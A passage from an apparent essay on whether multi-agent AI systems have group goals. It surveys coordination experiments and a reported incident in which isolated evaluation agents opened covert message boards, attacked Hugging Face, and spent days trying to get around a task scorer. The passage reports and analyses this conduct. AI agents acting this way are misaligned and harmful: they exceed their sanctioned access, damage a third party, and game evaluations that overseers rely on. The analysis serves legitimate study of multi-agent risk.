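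On the cybernetic account, a population of agents could have a goal without any of this. To test whether it does, an experimenter could disturb a state that only the group can have, as researchers did with the proportion of foragers in honeybee colonies.

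## Whether present AI collectives have goals of their own

A group can coordinate, or have a capability that most of its members lack, without having a goal of its own. Drivers at a busy roundabout coordinate closely, although each of them only wants to get home. In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton reported that nearly 800 people at a livestock show had separately guessed an ox's weight, and that the middle guess was within 1 per cent of it.

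Experiments on AI collectives mostly measure coordination or capability, so their results don't show, without further argument, that the members share a goal. It takes still more argument to show that the group has a goal that none of its members has.

### Synergy in a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and they did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 47, ten agents who all guess the same number can never win, because their total is always a multiple of ten, so they need to respond differently from one another.

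Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with details such as an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

One of Riedl's measures of coordination is synergy over time. It takes two agents' present guesses, asks how much they reveal about the pair's next guesses, and divides that information into four parts:

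information from both = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergy

Suppose that two agents each guess high or low, independently and equally often. Agent 2 always guesses at random, while agent 1's next guess depends on whether their present guesses match:

| Agent 1 now | Agent 2 now | Agent 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low |
| High | Low | High |
| Low | High | High |
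| Low | Low | Low |

If we know only that agent 1 has just guessed high, its next guess is equally likely to be high or low. Knowing only agent 2's guess doesn't help either. Knowing both lets us predict agent 1's next guess with certainty, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about what comes next, all of it synergy. If the two agents always guessed alike and never changed their minds, either guess would be enough to predict the next ones, and the information would be redundant.

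A staircase light with a switch at each end follows the same table, since it is on only when the switches are in different positions. The light has 1 bit of synergy but no goal. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, because it can arise in very simple systems.

Riedl found synergy under all three sets of instructions, although the evidence from any single group was weak. On one test, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups were significant at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the result depends on pooling many groups. The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The present guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in groups given that instruction, and even there they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three.

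The three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they won. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl suggests that a group's members need to agree on an aim and contribute different things. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single task.

These groups did correct a group-level error, the gap between the group's total and the target. But Riedl had told every agent to close that gap, and after each round every agent learned whether the total was too high or too low. The members therefore shared a goal from the start, and the instructions changed how they pursued it.

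### What extra copies add

A group can also become more capable with no interaction at all. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, studied copies of small language models whose weights stayed fixed, and found that adding copies helps only if their errors are not too closely correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the problem. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the answers of *n* copies is only as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

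n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between copies is one half, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to only about 2. Votes on open-ended questions can be more accurate than simple models predict, because wrong votes split among different answers, so the right answer needs fewer votes to win.

Ferreira also let the copies debate, revise one another's work or write on a shared board. None of these methods beat a simple vote that used the same amount of computing. Communication was more promising for tasks whose evidence would not fit into one copy's memory. On those tasks, how well a single copy could pass on several facts predicted whether the group could solve the task. Voting requires almost no coordination, so a group's gain in capability may not reflect how much its members coordinate.

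### Conventions that no agent chose

Interacting agents can settle on a common practice without anyone proposing it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents and asked both to choose a name from the same list. A pair earned a reward if the names matched and a penalty if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters. Whole populations still came to use one name, and some favoured particular names even when individual agents showed no such preference in their first choices.

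A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an agent with no history picks A or B equally often. When two agents disagree, the one that said A switches with probability 0.6, and the one that said B switches with probability 0.4. At their next attempt, both say B with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and both say A with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If they keep trying until they agree, they settle on B about 69 per cent of the time. In a large population whose members keep changing partners, this advantage accumulates until almost all of them say B.

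In this example, the bias is a real property of the population, but it comes from how individual agents react to disagreement, so a test of their first choices would miss it. It isn't a goal, because each agent only tries to match its partner and nothing compares the population's usage with a preferred name. Ashery and colleagues also found that a small group of agents that always used another name could tip a population to that name, much as enough phosphorus can tip a clear lake into its murky state.

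Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that language models have probably read about such experiments, so the agents may just be reproducing a known result. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the finding but accepts that more work is needed. Knowing that populations usually reach agreement would not tell an agent which of several arbitrary names the others will choose, so the objection doesn't fully explain the result. It applies more strongly to experiments where the models could have read the answer.

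Common training could also explain what happens on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. A theme may spread there because the agents influence one another, or because they have similar habits from training or similar instructions from their owners. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by hiding some agents' posts from others and seeing whether the theme still spreads.

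### The Hugging Face incident

The most elaborate AI collective so far arose by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart, and gave each its own task and limited computing time. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Many then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

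Three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

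Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks in the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon divided the work. The agent that had started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

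They also developed rules. An agent could claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent asked whether it should email a stranger for access to some data, and dropped the idea when another vetoed it. The rules did not always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead. Two agents appear to have independently invented personal mailboxes, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

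The investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. METR warns that this model had taken part in the incident, and that its analysis may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

### What the agents were after

The agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, so they spent days looking for a way around a check that OpenAI was not running.

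METR used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. Most gave more than one:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
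| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks information about the scorer mattered more, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

METR judges that the agents used the board to achieve some things that a single agent probably could not have, even with much more time. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its work, so it cannot see how the scorer handles the submission. Some agents arranged for a message to reach the board after they had stopped, which gave the others that information. However, by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination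 had helped and how much had distracted them.

### One group goal or many copies of one goal

The agents had different tasks, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped almost all of them. Hundreds could therefore work on it, each to raise its own score, just as passengers on a bus stuck in snow may all help dig it out, each to get home.

METR found that agents freely shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and saw little sign of agents leaving the work to others, so self-interest does not explain all of their behavior. Some agents mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective" in their reasoning. But an individual's goal for a group is not necessarily the group's own goal. A mother who works for her family's happiness, for example, is pursuing a goal of her own.

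An earlier event suggests that the aim lay in the individual copies. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared software store, which erased a previous message board. It started new agents the next day, and in little more than a day they had set up two new boards. The agent that founded the main one did not know about the other. The new agents had neither the old board's members nor its messages, so they cannot have inherited a goal from it. They did have the same kind of task and, in most cases, the same model. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels. The new board could still have acquired a goal of its own once it was running, and the four tests for a group goal address that possibility.

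*Substitution.* The board's work continued after its founder handed over to a successor, and large numbers of newcomers joined on 10 and 11 July. But nearly all of them were copies of the same model, and many had impossible tasks of their own, so they would probably have looked for a way around the scorer whatever the board was doing.

*Removal.* Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents suddenly stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. By then, all eleven agents that its analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply. By 13 July, another agent was coordinating some of the remaining work, which might count as compensating for the loss. But the attack had produced little of use by this point, and Hugging Face then shut the agents out, so this was not a fair test.

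Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, to inform the rest. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, because they had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and giving it up would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. The agent loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 3 in total, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if the agent values another's pass at more than 1/150 of its own. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then agreed because its own chances already seemed close to zero. Another abandoned an experiment that might have made it fail its own task. Both decisions fit agents that mainly pursue their own success and care a little about others.

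*Disturbing a state of the group.* One team of AI agents needed a file to stay in place, but it disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not answering messages. A teammate announced that it would restore the file after a countdown, and did so when no one vetoed it. This is error correction, but the teammate had noticed the missing file and knew what it was for. A honeybee colony can correct its number of foragers without any bee knowing that number.

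### A constructed replacement test

A better experiment could be modeled on the two-headed flatworms, in which one brief treatment changed what grew back after later cuts. The following version for AI agents is hypothetical.

Suppose 50 agents maintain a museum's online catalogue of 900 paintings. Their instructions tell them only to read a shared record, do the work it calls for and note what they have done. The target in the record is an English description of every painting. An experimenter changes this target once, to require a Welsh description of every painting as well. When the agents have finished, she replaces all 50 with new copies whose instructions do not mention Welsh. She then deletes 300 of the Welsh descriptions, which corresponds to cutting the worm again.

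If the new agents restore the missing descriptions, the new target has outlasted every agent that was present when it changed. But the new agents might only be filling obvious gaps, because the other 600 paintings still have Welsh descriptions. The experimenter could check this by changing the record back to English only and repeating the test. If the agents still wrote in Welsh, they would be imitating the catalogue rather than following the record.

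Even a clear success would have a simpler explanation. Each new agent may have read the record and adopted its target, as a new employee adopts the aims in a job description. In Ferreira's framework, a goal is data in a copy's memory, so the same copy can pursue any goal that someone loads into it. In that case, the target would have survived in the record, but every member would now have it as its own goal.

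A stricter version would hide the target from every agent. Each might see only the paintings in one gallery and a simple signal from the agents in charge of neighbouring galleries. The target would be a certain proportion of Welsh descriptions across the whole museum. If the group restored this proportion after a deletion, but failed to do so when the experimenter held the signals constant, the goal would belong to the group in the same sense that a steady proportion of foragers belongs to a honeybee colony.

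### What each account of goals implies

On the *cybernetic* account, the individual agents have goals, since they check their results and try again when they fall short. Riedl's groups also have a goal, since they correct the error in their total, but every member shares that goal. None of these studies has found a feedback loop among language-model agents with a set point that no member tracks. Such a loop seems quite possible to build, and the museum experiment could detect it.

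On the *organisational* account, the July collective had no goal, because its members did not keep one another in existence. They shared tools and left notes for their successors, but OpenAI supplied the computers, the electricity and the agents themselves. The messages also remained in storage after most of the agents had stopped, so the board did not depend on continued activity the way a living body does.

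On the *selected-effects* account, whether these agents or their collective have goals depends partly on whether training counts as selection. OpenAI thinks that the agents' habit of communicating grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, and that later training reinforced improvised versions of it. If this is selection, the purpose of communicating may be to earn a higher score on a task. But the training acted on the behaviour of one model, and nobody compared whole message boards and kept the best. On this account, each copy can therefore have a goal without the board having one. A future collective might have a goal of its own if developers repeatedly selected whole groups, along with their shared records, for their performance.

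The *interpretive* account is the most favourable to the idea that present AI collectives have goals of their own. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as an organisation with a boss who handed out jobs, which is a natural way to follow what happened. Someone who treated the whole board as one agent trying to beat the scorer would have expected it to turn quickly to a promising new approach, and it did so on 11 July, when more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack.

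Treating the board as hundreds of agents with similar aims, all reading the same news, predicts this equally well. It also better explains why some agents ignored requests to hold off or overwrote one another's work. On this evidence, the intentional stance works better for the separate agents than for the board as a whole.
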